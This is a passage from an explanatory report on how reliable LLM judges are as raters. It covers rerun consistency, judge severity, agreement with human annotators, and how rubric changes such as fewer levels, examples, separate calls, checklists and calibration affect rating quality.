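*Interpretable, Fairly Evaluated Automated L2 Speaking Assessment that Beats the Single-Human Ceiling* (Uehara, 2026) gives an unusually precise example, because about 80 trained raters had scored the same 140 English speeches, most of them by learners. For fluency, a single rater's reliability was 0.371, so even a perfect judge would have a correlation of only about 0.61 with one rater. Averaging the scores of more raters raises this maximum correlation, because the average of $k$ raters has a reliability of $kR_1/(1+(k-1)R_1)$, where $R_1$ is the reliability of one rater.

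| Raters averaged | Reliability | Highest possible correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.37 | 0.61 |
| 3 | 0.64 | 0.80 |
| 10 | 0.86 | 0.92 |
| 80 | 0.98 | 0.99 |

Uehara built an automatic scorer that combines measurements of pauses and speech rate with an LLM's fluency score. Its scores had a rank correlation of 0.818 with the average of the 80 raters. The expected correlation with a single rater is about 0.50, so a reader who saw only that comparison might think the scorer was much worse.

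The raters' correlations with the consensus had a mean of 0.62 and a median of 0.73. The mean is lower because some raters agreed very poorly with the rest, either because they were careless or because they listened for something else. The scorer agreed with the consensus more closely than 81% of the raters did.

The ceiling assumes that differences of taste are error, but a judge could learn one annotator's taste and match that person's ratings better than the formula allows. It also assumes that the judge's errors are unrelated to the annotators'. If both overrate long answers, for example, the observed correlation can exceed the ceiling even if the judge is poor at assessing quality.

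### Running the same judge again

Rerunning an LLM judge on the same answers is much easier than bringing back a panel of physicians. Haldar and Hockenmaier repeated their runs on MT-Bench and on SummaC, where the judge decides whether a summary is factually consistent with its article. The table gives Krippendorff's alpha across each judge's three identical runs.

| Judge | SummaC (yes or no) | MT-Bench (A, B or tie) |
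|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.33 | 0.27 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled version) | 0.63 | 0.51 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 0.79 | 0.56 |

None reached 0.8, the usual threshold for good agreement. When the models rated the SummEval summaries from 1 to 5, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen 3 repeated their ratings of coherence and factual consistency fairly well, but all three models were inconsistent on fluency.

These models are old, and several studies from the second half of 2026 have newer figures. In *Behind Aggregate Scores*, Yorke (2026) had GPT-4.1 compare two models' answers to 500 prompts and repeated every run. Before their main experiment, Rao and Callison-Burch had GPT-5.6 Luna judge each of 82 text-and-criterion pairs from their ordinal panels twice. For *ListQA* (2026), a benchmark of questions whose answers are lists of facts, GPT-OSS 120B scored three models' answers five times.

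| Study | Judge | Task | Runs compared | Same result in every run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haldar and Hockenmaier | Qwen 3 32B | Choose the better conversation | 3 | 61% |
| Yorke | GPT-4.1, reasoning first | Choose the better answer | 2 | 79–82% |
| Yorke | GPT-4.1, verdict only | Choose the better answer | 2 | 93–98% |
| Rao and Callison-Burch | GPT-5.6 Luna | Rate texts on single criteria | 2 | 87% |
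| *ListQA* | GPT-OSS 120B | Score lists of facts | 5 | 86–90% |

The newer judges seem more consistent, but the tasks differ too much to attribute this to the models alone. A list of facts leaves less room for judgment than a conversation, and the GPT-4.1 version dates from April 2025. Each extra run is also another chance for a result to change, so 86% over five runs indicates more consistency than 87% over two.

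*LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) comes closest to testing recent models on a subjective ordinal scale. Twelve LLM judges, including Claude Opus 4.6, scored 2,377 student essays in Portuguese and English at least three times each. One or two runs were enough for a reliability of 0.80. A judge this reliable is consistent enough for many purposes, even if individual scores still change between runs.

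### Where the variation comes from

A language model gives every possible next word or digit a score and turns the scores into probabilities. A setting called the temperature, $T$, controls how strongly the model favours the highest score:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k/T}}{\sum_m e^{z_m/T}}$$

Suppose a judge is about to write its rating. The digit 3 has a score $z$ of 2.0, the digit 4 has 1.5, and the other digits have negligible probability. The judge writes 3 about 62% of the time at a temperature of 1, 67% at 0.7, and 92% at 0.2. At zero, the software always picks the digit with the highest score instead of drawing at random.

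An LLM judge can change its verdict on a rerun even at temperature zero, where it should in principle repeat itself exactly. Yorke used temperature zero and a fixed version of GPT-4.1, and on average a rerun of the standard setup changed the outcome (win, tie or loss) for 21.2% of the prompts. A likely cause is rounding. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order of an addition can affect the sum. With three significant digits, 1000 + 4 rounds back to 1000, and adding another 4 still leaves 1000. Adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1000 + 8 rounds to 1010. A company that hosts a model processes many users' requests together, and the size of the batch can change the order in which the chips add numbers. If two words have almost equal scores, a tiny difference can change which one the model picks.

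One changed word matters more when a judge writes an explanation before its verdict, because everything after that word can change, including the conclusion. Yorke's results fit this account. With criteria that put accuracy first, 19.3% of the outcomes changed between runs when GPT-4.1 reasoned before its verdict, compared with 2.0% when it gave the verdict alone. But under the standard criteria, dropping the reasoning also raised the share of ties from 18.5% to 43.5%. Removing the reasoning to get repeatable verdicts may therefore make the judge distinguish less between answers.

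Repeated judgments differ most often on close cases. Repeating a judgment changed the outcome 43.4% of the time when an earlier run of the standard setup had produced an exact tie, and about 5% of the time when that run had shown a strong preference. Rao and Callison-Burch saw the same pattern with the decision model Jev. Over five passes through the chemistry answers and some of the health advice, Jev's verdict changed only on items where its estimated chance that the item met the criterion averaged 40 to 60%. The threshold model described earlier predicts this pattern.

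Turning off random sampling doesn't make a judge more accurate either. Haldar and Hockenmaier tested this on SummaC using balanced accuracy, which averages the judge's accuracy on consistent summaries with its accuracy on inconsistent ones.

| Judge | One run with sampling (average) | Sampling off | Majority of three runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 59.1% | 58.4% | 61.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled version) | 69.8% | 69.3% | 72.3% |
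| Qwen 3 32B | 79.4% | 79.2% | 80.6% |

They conclude that eliminating the variation hurts performance, but only by a small amount, no more than the normal differences between runs. Taking a majority vote has a larger effect, but it doesn't help if the judge gives the same answer every time. A judge that takes the most probable word at every step also doesn't necessarily reach its most probable verdict. Its most likely explanation may end in "consistent" even though most of the explanations it could write end in "inconsistent".

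How much voting helps depends on how evenly the judge's verdicts are split. If a judge picks answer A in 75% of runs, a majority vote of three runs picks A 84% of the time, and a majority vote of eleven picks it 97% of the time. If the judge picks A in only 55% of runs, a majority vote of eleven picks it just 63% of the time. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), a study of 29 tasks, found that a majority vote needed eleven runs on average to have a 95% chance of matching the verdict of 50 runs. When the split is nearly even, it would make more sense to report a tie than to add more runs.

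### Consistent judges that miss what people value

Repeated runs reduce only the last term of the model above, $e_{ijt}$, and leave a judge's severity and particular opinions unchanged. Sunkavalli's essay judges were consistent, but on a scale from 0 to 1,000 the average scores of the harshest and most lenient judges were 219 points apart. The correlations with human scores did not reveal this difference, because they were similar for all twelve judges, between 0.47 and 0.56. Updating a model to a newer version moved its scores by up to 133 points. The standard deviation of severity among the LLM judges was 8 to 15 times that among trained human raters of the English essays. Severity may be a minor problem among physicians, but it is a major one when a developer replaces one LLM judge with another.

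A judge can also give almost the same scores each time and still rank answers badly. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, Tiwari (2026) had two small, locally run models score 300 answers from 0 to 100, three times each. Nine people scored the same answers.

| Judge | Same score in all three runs | Correlation with human average | Average excess over human score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 97.3% | 0.275 | 23.0 points |
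| Qwen 2.5 7B | 92.3% | 0.340 | 9.5 points |

The more consistent judge was less accurate. Noise in the human scores can't explain the low correlations, because the annotators' scores had an average correlation of 0.967 with each other. That is unusually high for a quality score, and it may have been because the answers came from a version of GPT-2, a very weak model by current standards, which could have made the good ones easy to tell from the bad. Both judges are also old, so the exact correlations are weak evidence about current models.

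Choi and colleagues similarly found, with newer judges, that image ratings had high reliability in their item response analysis but almost no correlation with human scores. The trivial prompt changes in the same study also affected the image judges most. For each version of the prompt, they measured the spread in estimated quality among items within a rating level, then calculated how much that spread differed between versions. The difference was usually below 30% for text. For images it ranged from 16% to 132%, and Gemini 2.5 Flash was at or above 100% on every image criterion. The high reliability of the image ratings may partly reflect their 11-point scale, which allows finer estimates than the three-point and yes-or-no scales used for dialogues.

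Agreement between different judges is no more reliable as evidence that their scores are correct. In Tiwari's study, the two judges' scores correlated at 0.53 with each other, more strongly than either did with the human scores. The earlier comparison of rubric judges suggested that missing conventions could lead judges to make the same errors. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues, 2026) examined the problem on a larger scale, with 42 judges and two sets of questions and answers in Indian languages. One set has 1,182 answers about health, finance and everyday life in eight languages, each rated by three people and by five judges, including GPT-4, Grok 4 and DeepSeek-R1.

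The table gives the average correlation between two judges, between two people, and between a judge and a person. The last column corrects the judge–person correlation for noise, using the ceiling formula, by dividing it by the square root of the product of the other two correlations.

| Criterion | Two judges | Two people | Judge and person | Judge and person, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task quality | 0.53 | 0.47 | 0.42 | 0.83 |
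| Hallucinations | 0.35 | 0.36 | 0.24 | 0.67 |
| Linguistic acceptability | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.21 | 0.58 |

Task quality means whether an answer meets requirements that a rater can check, and here the judges came fairly close to the annotators. On the other two criteria, which Mukherjee and colleagues classify as subjective, the judges agreed with one another about as much as people did. If both groups had been measuring the same quality, a judge and a person should have agreed about as much too. (Calling hallucinations subjective is debatable, since invented facts are often checkable.)

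The geometry in the title is another way to express these correlations. After subtracting the average from a judge's ratings, we can treat the remaining numbers as the coordinates of a vector, one per answer. The human ratings give a second vector in the same way, and the cosine of the angle between the two vectors is the correlation. The angle is 0° when the judge and the humans rank the answers identically with proportional gaps, 60° when the correlation is 0.5, and 90° when the ratings are uncorrelated. Averaging several judges' ratings cancels their separate errors and turns the combined vector towards whatever the judges have in common.

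For a fair comparison, the researchers held out one annotator and measured the angle from that person, and from the judges, to the average of the other two annotators. On linguistic acceptability, the angle was 64.4° for the held-out person and 75.4° for a single judge. Averaging all five judges reduced it to 67.6°, and extrapolating to an unlimited number of similar judges gave 66.5°, which is still farther from the average than the one person. On hallucinations, the extrapolated panel was also farther than the one person, but by less than one degree. On task quality, two judges were enough to beat the one person.

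The mismatch was larger on the second set, which contains medical advice in Hindi, Kannada and Malayalam. When 14 judges chose the better of two answers, their average kappa was 0.445 with one another and only 0.128 with the human choices. Some disagreements involved access to care, cost, unnecessary treatment and emotional tone. The dataset doesn't identify individual annotators, so the researchers couldn't calculate how much they agreed with one another.

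Training three open models on human ratings mostly taught them to spread out their scores. Their scores covered about a third of the annotators' range before training and slightly more than all of it afterward, but their correlation with the human ratings rose only from 0.08 to 0.13.

The gap between judge–judge and judge–human agreement also varied by language. On the eight-language set, it was 0.227 in Bengali and almost zero in Telugu, so a developer can't assume that a check in one language holds for another. Task quality was the only checkable criterion in the study, so it is hard to know whether judges did better on it because it was checkable or for some other reason.

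## Which changes to a rubric make ratings more reliable?

When an LLM judge gives unreliable ratings, rewriting the rubric is usually cheaper than trying another judge. Common changes are reducing the number of levels, adding anchor examples, rewording an unclear criterion, and replacing a broad criterion with yes-or-no questions. Some researchers have measured whether such changes make raters agree more with one another, and others have measured whether they make LLM judges agree more with people. A change can improve agreement among raters without improving agreement between judges and people.

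### How many levels

Li and colleagues tested which rating scale brings annotators' scores closest to those of LLM judges. Twelve annotators and six LLM judges scored the same 150 items on scales of 0–5, 0–10 and 0–100. The items came in equal numbers from six benchmarks, including SummEval and MT-Bench. The table compares the annotators' average scores with the judges'.

| Scale | ICC (absolute agreement) | Average gap, as a share of the scale |
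|---|---|---|
| 0–5 | 0.853 | 11.1% |
| 0–10 | 0.805 | 12.2% |
| 0–100 | 0.840 | 11.5% |

Agreement was highest on the 0–5 scale, with the 0–100 scale a close second, but this doesn't show that fewer levels are better. Raters could give fractions such as 3.7 on all three scales, so the study varied the range of the numbers and not the number of levels. The differences are also small, and the main results have no confidence intervals. The best scale differed between benchmarks. It was 0–10 on MT-Bench, with an ICC of 0.570 against 0.517 for 0–5, and 0–100 on STS-B, which asks how similar two sentences are in meaning.

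The study also compared each judge's own scores across the three scales. If changing the scale changed only the units, these scores would match after rescaling. They nearly matched for toxic language, where the ICC across the scales averaged 0.949. On MT-Bench the average was only 0.740, and for the small model Mistral 7B it was 0.479. Changing the range therefore seems to change how a judge assesses a subjective quality, so it is risky to compare results from studies that used different scales.

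*PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests whether chatbots misuse what they remember about a user, for instance by bringing up a medical condition in reply to a question about work. In a pilot that varied the number of rubric levels from five to ten, three judges rated 30 samples.

| Levels | All three judges agree exactly | Normalized variance of the ratings |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 40.0% | 0.073 |
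| 6 | 34.5% | 0.095 |
| 7 | 33.3% | 0.080 |
| 8 | 10.0% | 0.113 |
| 9 | 6.7% | 0.096 |
| 10 | 13.3% | 0.088 |

Exact agreement falls as a rubric gains levels even if the judges' impressions stay the same, so the drop from 40.0% to 6.7% does not by itself show that their impressions differed more. Suppose two judges' impressions of every reply differ by a tenth of the scale's length. With five equal levels, a threshold lies between the two impressions about half the time, so the judges give the same rating to about 50% of replies. With nine equal levels, a threshold lies between them about 90% of the time, and exact agreement drops to about 10%.

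The last column is fairer because it accounts for the length of the scale. Five levels still have the lowest variance, but it is only about a third higher with nine levels, and it is lower with ten levels than with six. With 30 samples, much of this could be chance. Pulipaka and colleagues chose five levels for these ratings. For a separate set of questions where remembering *helps* the user, they used only three, because they found finer distinctions hard to validate.

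Using fewer levels also discards information, but often only a little. Suppose a rater's impressions scatter around the true quality with a standard deviation of 10% of the scale's length. Rounding them to five equal levels raises the total error to about 11.5%, compared with about 10.4% for ten levels and almost exactly 10% for a hundred. A noisy rater therefore gains little from more than five levels and almost nothing from more than ten. Each additional level also needs its own description and adds another threshold where outputs can be hard to classify.

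### Scores between the levels

A developer can get finer scores from an LLM judge without adding levels. Instead of keeping only the digit the judge writes, the developer can average the levels, weighting each by the probability the judge gives it:

$$r = \frac{\sum_i p_i\,s_i}{\sum_i p_i}$$

Here $s_i$ is a level and $p_i$ is the probability that the judge writes it. Dividing by the sum leaves out any probability the judge gives to words that aren't levels.

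The judge in the earlier example on temperature wrote a 3 with probability 62% and a 4 with probability 38%, which gives a weighted score of 3.38. Another answer might get a 3 with probability 95% and a 4 with probability 5%, for a score of 3.05. If the judge always wrote the most probable digit, both answers would get a 3, and the difference between them would be lost. Weighting also removes the noise from sampling the digit at random, and it makes the score less sensitive to small changes in the prompt when an answer is near the threshold between two ratings. If a typo in the prompt shifts two percentage points of probability from 3 to 4, the weighted score rises by only 0.02, whereas the written rating could jump a whole level.

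The probability-weighted average treats the levels as equally spaced, as any average of ordinal ratings does. It also gives a 3 both when the judge puts all its probability on 3 and when it splits its probability evenly between 1 and 5. The average works less well when the judge explains its reasoning first, because the finished explanation may make one level almost certain. The probabilities then no longer reflect the other explanations the judge could have written. Averaging the ratings from several runs captures that variation but takes more compute.

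### Examples, context and separate calls

Huynh, Shelby and colleagues (2026) used these weighted scores to test several rubric edits in *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement*. They used existing human ratings and gave the edited rubrics only to the judges, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B. Annotators had scored student essays from three writing tasks, both overall and on criteria such as organization and word choice. Experts had rated how well each of 250 chatbot replies followed the user's instructions and had answered a yes-or-no question about each part of those instructions.

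The original rubrics for separate criteria had no examples. Huynh and colleagues first put all the criteria in one call to the judge, then gave each criterion its own call. In a third version, they kept the separate calls and added context and three sample texts with high, medium and low scores. The table shows Kendall's tau between the judge's ratings and the human ratings. For the essays, each figure is an average over four or five criteria.

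| Task | Judge | One call for all criteria | One call per criterion | Separate calls, examples and context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Essays, task 1 | GPT-4o | 0.44 | 0.45 | 0.54 |
| Essays, task 1 | Llama 3.1 70B | 0.52 | 0.54 | 0.52 |
| Essays, task 4 | GPT-4o | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.67 |
| Essays, task 4 | Llama 3.1 70B | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Essays, task 6 | GPT-4o | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.62 |
| Essays, task 6 | Llama 3.1 70B | 0.57 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
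| Following instructions | GPT-4o | 0.17 | 0.46 | 0.47 |
| Following instructions | Llama 3.1 70B | 0.17 | 0.45 | 0.43 |

Separate calls helped most with instruction following. When the judges had to answer all the yes-or-no questions at once, they were strongly biased towards "yes". This supports Rao and Callison-Burch's choice of a separate call for each criterion. The benefit was smaller on the essays, and GPT-4o hardly gained from separate calls.

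Adding examples and context to the rubric improved GPT-4o's ratings on every essay criterion. On word choice in task 1, its tau rose from 0.452 to 0.554. The same change lowered Llama's tau on three of the five criteria for that task: word choice (0.547 to 0.507), sentence fluency (0.559 to 0.523), and organization (0.547 to 0.529). All three drops were statistically significant. GPT-4o started well behind Llama on this task and ended about level with it, so it may have had more errors for the examples to correct. A developer who tested the new rubric only on GPT-4o would not have seen that it made Llama's ratings worse.

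The examples made little difference for instruction following. Huynh and colleagues point out that these examples came with different yes-or-no questions from the ones the judge had to answer, whereas the sample essays were written for the same task as the essay being scored.

The researchers also cut the number of examples in the rubrics for overall essay scores from between 10 and 18 to three. GPT-4o's tau fell from 0.437 to 0.387 on task 1 and from 0.695 to 0.687 on task 4, but rose from 0.629 to 0.644 on task 6. The original examples included explanations of their scores on tasks 1 and 4, but not on task 6. Explaining why an essay received a 4 may therefore be more useful than adding another essay with a 4, though three tasks are too few to be sure.

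The effect of adding text to a rubric also depends on who writes it. *ResearchRubrics* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested changes to rubrics for long research reports written by AI agents. According to the summary of its results in *Agreement Without Alignment* (Han and Kim, 2026), adding concrete examples to the criteria helped, but having a language model expand the criteria hurt.

### Rewriting the clauses that judges dispute

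If judges disagree about a clause in the rubric, its wording may be unclear. A developer could therefore use these disagreements to find unclear clauses and rewrite them, without paying for human ratings. Han and Kim tested this in October 2026 with five judges: Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite.

Han and Kim used news summaries from SummEval, medical conversations from HealthBench and chatbot replies from USR. An editor model, Claude Opus 5.5, split the SummEval and USR rubrics into small clauses, while the 34 HealthBench criteria stayed as they were. Five judges then gave a pass-or-fail verdict on every clause for a fifth of the material. For each quality, Han and Kim selected the clauses the judges disagreed on most, up to five and never more than half. The editor rewrote each selected clause after reading the disputed cases and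 the judges' reasons. Where possible, Han and Kim also attached examples that all five judges had passed or all five had failed. The judges then scored the remaining material with both the old and new rubrics.

Adding examples to almost any clause might raise agreement, so the experiment included a random-clause control to test whether choosing disputed clauses mattered. Han and Kim selected 23 disputed clauses for one version of the rubric and drew 23 at random from the remaining clauses for the other. The same editor rewrote both sets under the same instructions and the same rule for adding examples. If both versions had raised agreement equally, searching for disputed clauses would have been pointless.

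Han and Kim fixed their hypotheses and nine main comparisons before the evaluation, which took 129,770 requests to the judges. They counted a change in Krippendorff's alpha as an effect only if it was at least 0.05 and its 95% confidence interval excluded zero. The table shows the nine differences. Agreement with people is Kendall's tau for SummEval, Spearman's rank correlation for USR, and, for HealthBench, macro F1, an accuracy measure that gives equal weight to met and unmet criteria.

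| Material | Alpha among judges, compared with the original rubric | Agreement with people, compared with the original rubric | Alpha among judges, compared with the random-clause control |
|---|---|---|---|
| SummEval | +0.069 | −0.007 | +0.074 |
| HealthBench | −0.012 | −0.023 | +0.003 |
| USR | +0.027 | +0.005 | +0.007 |

On SummEval, rewriting the disputed clauses increased agreement among the judges, as intended. Alpha rose from 0.577 to 0.646, whereas rewriting random clauses gave an alpha of 0.572. The disputed clauses were ones the judges had read differently. The judges' agreement with the experts did not detectably change, though the confidence interval for the difference, −0.037 to 0.021, allows for a small gain or loss.

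The likely reason is that the editor had no way of knowing what the experts meant. Rewriting an ambiguous clause can lead all five judges to read it the same way, but the editor can't tell from their verdicts which reading the experts used. The random-clause version agreed slightly better with people than the disputed-clause version on all three sets. The gap was 0.022 on SummEval, 0.007 on HealthBench and 0.012 on USR, though all three confidence intervals included zero.

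The other two sets are weaker tests. On HealthBench, Han and Kim rewrote only five of the 34 criteria, covering 15% of the cases, and had no suitable examples to attach to any of the five. On USR, the judges already agreed well on several qualities. Three of the five judges also came from the same model family as the editor, which may have helped them interpret its wording the same way.

Negative wording also caused problems in preliminary checks. One HealthBench criterion passes a reply only if it does *not* ask the user for more information. Claude Haiku 4.5 correctly explained that a reply failed because it asked for information, but then marked the criterion as met. GPT-6 Luna also passed the reply, without giving a reason. A developer could avoid the negative wording by asking whether the reply requests information and counting "yes" as a fault.

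A developer can delete disputed criteria instead of rewriting them. *CalibratedRubric* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) starts with a large pool of criteria and counts how often all the judges agree on each. An earlier method kept a criterion only if the judges agreed on every answer. If three judges independently make errors on 5% of yes-or-no verdicts, they all agree on one answer about 86% of the time, but on all of 20 answers only about 5% of the time. The earlier method would then discard about 95% of the criteria, even if they were well written.

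CalibratedRubric uses a softer score:

$$\hat{q} = \frac{1 + n_{\text{agree}}}{2 + n_{\text{total}}}$$

A criterion on which the judges agree for 17 of 20 answers scores 18/22, or 0.82. A criterion with full agreement on only two answers scores lower, at 0.75, because two answers are little evidence. The developer keeps the criteria that score above a chosen cut-off. On the JudgmentBench tasks, keeping only those criteria raised agreement with human labels from a kappa of 0.604 to 0.743.

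The gain is larger than any that Han and Kim found, but removing the criteria that judges find hard would be expected to make ratings more reliable anyway. It may also change what the rubric measures. If judges disagree about whether a proof is elegant but agree about whether it has fewer than ten lines, the filter drops elegance and keeps the line count. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that consistent application is necessary but not sufficient for experts to endorse a criterion.

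Their method also uses a version of the item response model described earlier to find criteria that separate good systems from bad ones. A criterion that every system meets is perfectly reliable but doesn't show which system is better. On one group of financial tasks, choosing the most informative criteria reduced the number needed to reach a target correlation with the full ranking from 131 to 49.

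### Yes-or-no criteria

Many recent benchmarks replace levels with a checklist. For *PRBench* (Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues, 2025), 182 professionals wrote 1,100 tasks in finance and law, each with 10 to 30 criteria that a reply either meets or doesn't. Each criterion must test one thing, contain all the information needed to judge it, and be objective enough for most readers to agree on the verdict. The list should cover everything a perfect reply needs without counting the same mistake twice.

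A checklist removes the thresholds between levels of overall quality, and its total averages out some of the errors in individual verdicts. Suppose a reply is judged on 20 equally important criteria, and the judge independently gets 10% of the verdicts wrong. The total then has a standard deviation of about 7 points out of 100. But a reply that meets every criterion averages only 90 points, because every error lowers its score. And if the judge misunderstands the topic, it may get many related verdicts wrong together, and those errors won't cancel.

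Yes-or-no verdicts on individual criteria are also partly subjective. On 101 PRBench tasks, two experts judging the same replies reached an average Cohen's kappa of 0.589. GPT-4.1 and o4-mini agreed with the experts about as well, with kappas of 0.605 and 0.603. In a separate check, independent experts endorsed 93.9% of the criteria. Experts can therefore agree that a criterion belongs in the rubric and still disagree about whether a reply meets it. For example, they may differ on how much explanation is enough to satisfy "Explains the tax risk".

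A checklist also needs weights. PRBench assigns each criterion one of six categories, from "critically important" to "critically detrimental", and then a number between −10 and 10. Suppose one criterion has a weight of 10 and three others have weights of 5, 3 and 2. A reply that meets only the first gets 10 of 20 points, and so does a reply that meets only the other three, although it lacks something the rubric's writer considers essential. Sharma and colleagues label the criteria in their research rubrics as mandatory or optional, so a developer can check whether a reply has met the minimum, which a weighted total alone can't show.

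Negative criteria catch the mistakes a rubric's author expects, but even a careful author misses some. A legal reply could satisfy every criterion and still recommend an illegal step that nobody thought to list. A rater who gives an overall score can take such a mistake into account, and can also consider how the parts of a response fit together. An essay may have a thesis, evidence and a conclusion that each earn a "yes" and still not make a coherent argument.

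In the instruction-following data used by Huynh and colleagues, the same experts rated replies overall and answered the yes-or-no questions, but the tau between their overall ratings and their shares of "yes" answers was below 0.6. The share of "yes" answers gives every part of the instructions equal weight, and the experts may not have done so in their overall ratings.

Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026), in *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, a report from the research organization RAND, compared a single rubric with four more elaborate methods:

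- A *single rubric* gives the judge the scale and level descriptions in one call.
- A *list of items* has the judge give each required element a 0 or 1 in a separate call, then adds up the results.
- *Criteria decomposition* has a language model divide a general rubric into weighted criteria and sub-criteria.
- *Metaprompting* has a language model rewrite the rubric in more detail.
- *Prompt optimization* has a program search for wording that gives the smallest error on artificial examples.

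The table shows two of the comparisons. The biology answers came with expert lists of 1 to 22 required items, while experts had given each student essay one overall score from 1 to 6. Each figure is the average gap between the judge's score and the experts' score, as a share of the scale.

| Judge | Biology, single rubric | Biology, list of items | Essays, single rubric | Essays, decomposed criteria |
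|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 12.0% | 14.4% | 13.4% | 13.6% |
| GPT-4o | 13.1% | 14.6% | 11.9% | 15.5% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 15.2% | 13.6% | 12.8% | 14.2% |
| GPT-4o mini | 17.5% | 14.8% | 12.9% | 16.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 26.3% | 15.5% | 13.6% | 18.0% |

The list helped the three smaller models with the biology answers, perhaps because they could not reliably handle many items at once. For the two larger models, the single rubric had a slightly smaller error. With only 48 answers, most of these differences are within the margin of error. On a second biology task, where an AI agent had to order DNA, the list did worse than the single rubric for all five models.

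Decomposition increased every model's error on the essays. It did much worse on HarmBench, where judges score how far a reply complies with a harmful request. Errors there were 1.7 to 2.9 times those of the single rubric. Metaprompting made little difference on most of the essays but raised the HarmBench error from 10–15% to 44–52%. Prompt optimization was also erratic. It raised GPT-4o's error on the essays from 11.9% to 33.3%, probably because the artificial examples differed from real ones.

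Dev and colleagues recommend the single rubric as the default. The improvement they report for it, 9 to 25 percentage points, is over weaker baseline judges, not over the other methods. Their models are now old, and the trend in the biology results suggests that stronger judges need even less help with long lists.

These results don't necessarily contradict the benefit of separate calls in Huynh and colleagues' study, because the two studies compared the judge with different kinds of human scores. Huynh and colleagues compared its score for organization with a human score for organization. Dev and colleagues combined its scores for several criteria and compared the total with one overall human score. That total could differ from the human score even if the judge scored every criterion correctly. Scoring criteria separately makes most sense when people also scored them separately, or when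 the developer wants to know what to fix. Asking the judge for a single overall score is safer when the goal is to reproduce an overall human score.

### Fixed rubrics with quoted evidence

*From Rubrics to Reliable Scores* (Hong, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes Rulers, a method that combines a checklist with human scores. A language model first turns the rubric into a detailed checklist, which stays the same for every text so that the judge doesn't reinterpret the rubric each time. The judge then marks each item as absent, partly present or clearly present, and cites evidence from the text for its verdicts. For item types that allow it, a program checks that the evidence appears in the text.

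The last step adjusts the judge's scores to the human scale, using 200 texts that people have already scored. A regression predicts the human score from the judge's scores on the separate qualities. The program then sets thresholds on the predicted scores so that each level is as common as it is in the human scores. If people gave the top level to 10% of the 200 texts, the program sets the threshold for that level so that the highest 10% of predicted scores lie above it. It uses the same thresholds for new texts. This corrects scores that are consistently too high or too low, as well as a judge's underuse of the ends of the scale.

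Hong and colleagues also applied the adjustment to a judge that just read the rubric and gave a score. The table shows the quadratic-weighted kappas between GPT-4o mini's scores and human scores.

| Texts | Direct score | Direct score, adjusted | Rulers without evidence | Full Rulers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student essays (ASAP 2.0) | 0.46 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.71 |
| Summaries (SummHF) | 0.33 | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.40 |
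| Essays by English learners (DREsS) | 0.24 | 0.34 | 0.51 | 0.53 |
| Descriptions of data (WebNLG) | 0.49 | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.61 |

Using human scores improved even the simplest judge, by between 0.04 and 0.10. Full Rulers did better still, especially on essays. Part of its lead may come from the regression, which had several scores per text under Rulers but only one under direct scoring. With more scores, the regression could estimate how much each quality mattered to the human raters, which a checklist doesn't show.

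Letting the judge reinterpret the original rubric for each text lowered reliability by 0.02 to 0.07. Having the judge quote evidence raised it by only 0.02 to 0.05, which is small compared with the uncertainty in these figures. But quotations also let a person check a disputed verdict without rereading the whole text. The program can confirm that a quotation is genuine, but not that it supports the verdict, and the judge can't quote something that is missing from the text.

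Rulers also did worse than another checklist method on the summaries when either Llama model was the judge. A developer who changes the judge or the task has to refit the adjustment, which requires texts with human scores.

### Rewriting one vague level

Suppose a rubric for clarity has five levels, and the description of level 4 is:

> The answer is mostly clear, with minor issues.

The description doesn't specify who has to find the answer clear, what counts as an issue, or when an issue is minor. A more precise version could be:

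> A reader who has finished school but never studied the subject can follow the answer, except in one or two places. A place counts if the answer uses a technical term whose meaning it never makes clear, or leaves out a step the reader needs. Quote each place. An answer with no such place gets a 5, and one with three or four gets a 3. Ignore length, spelling and factual errors. If you are unsure whether a place counts, do not count it.

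Suppose a chatbot explains compound interest in three sentences: "Put £1,000 in an account that pays 5% compounded annually, and you have £1,050 after a year. In the second year you earn interest on the whole £1,050, which brings you to £1,102.50. So compare accounts by their AER."

Under the old description, one rater might consider the unexplained abbreviation minor and give a 4, while another might give a 3 because the reader can't use the advice. Under the new description, "AER" counts because the answer never makes its meaning clear. The jump from the calculation to the advice also counts, because the answer doesn't say why this is the figure to compare. "Compounded annually" is doubtful, since the second sentence shows what it means without defining it. The rule for doubtful places excludes it, so the answer has two places and gets a 4. The developer could add this answer to the rubric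 as an anchor example, with the explanation.

The new description has its own problems. An answer with two unexplained terms gets the same level whether it is three sentences or three pages long, although the missing definitions do more harm in the shorter answer. An answer that defines every term and includes every step gets a 5 even if its order is confusing. The developer could add a rule about order, but the next batch of answers might well reveal another gap.

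The developer also needs to check the new description against human ratings. Several readers from the intended audience could rate 50 new answers for clarity without seeing either description, and the judge could rate the same answers under both. If the judge is more likely to give an answer the same rating each time under the new description, but agrees less with the readers, then unexplained terms and missing steps were probably not what made the answers hard to follow.

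## What does rating noise do to a comparison of models?

To compare two models, a developer usually averages each model's ratings and subtracts one average from the other. Some rating errors cancel in the subtraction, and others shrink as the developer adds questions. The most harmful errors favour one model's answers over the other's, so they neither cancel nor shrink.

### Offsets that cancel and offsets that don't

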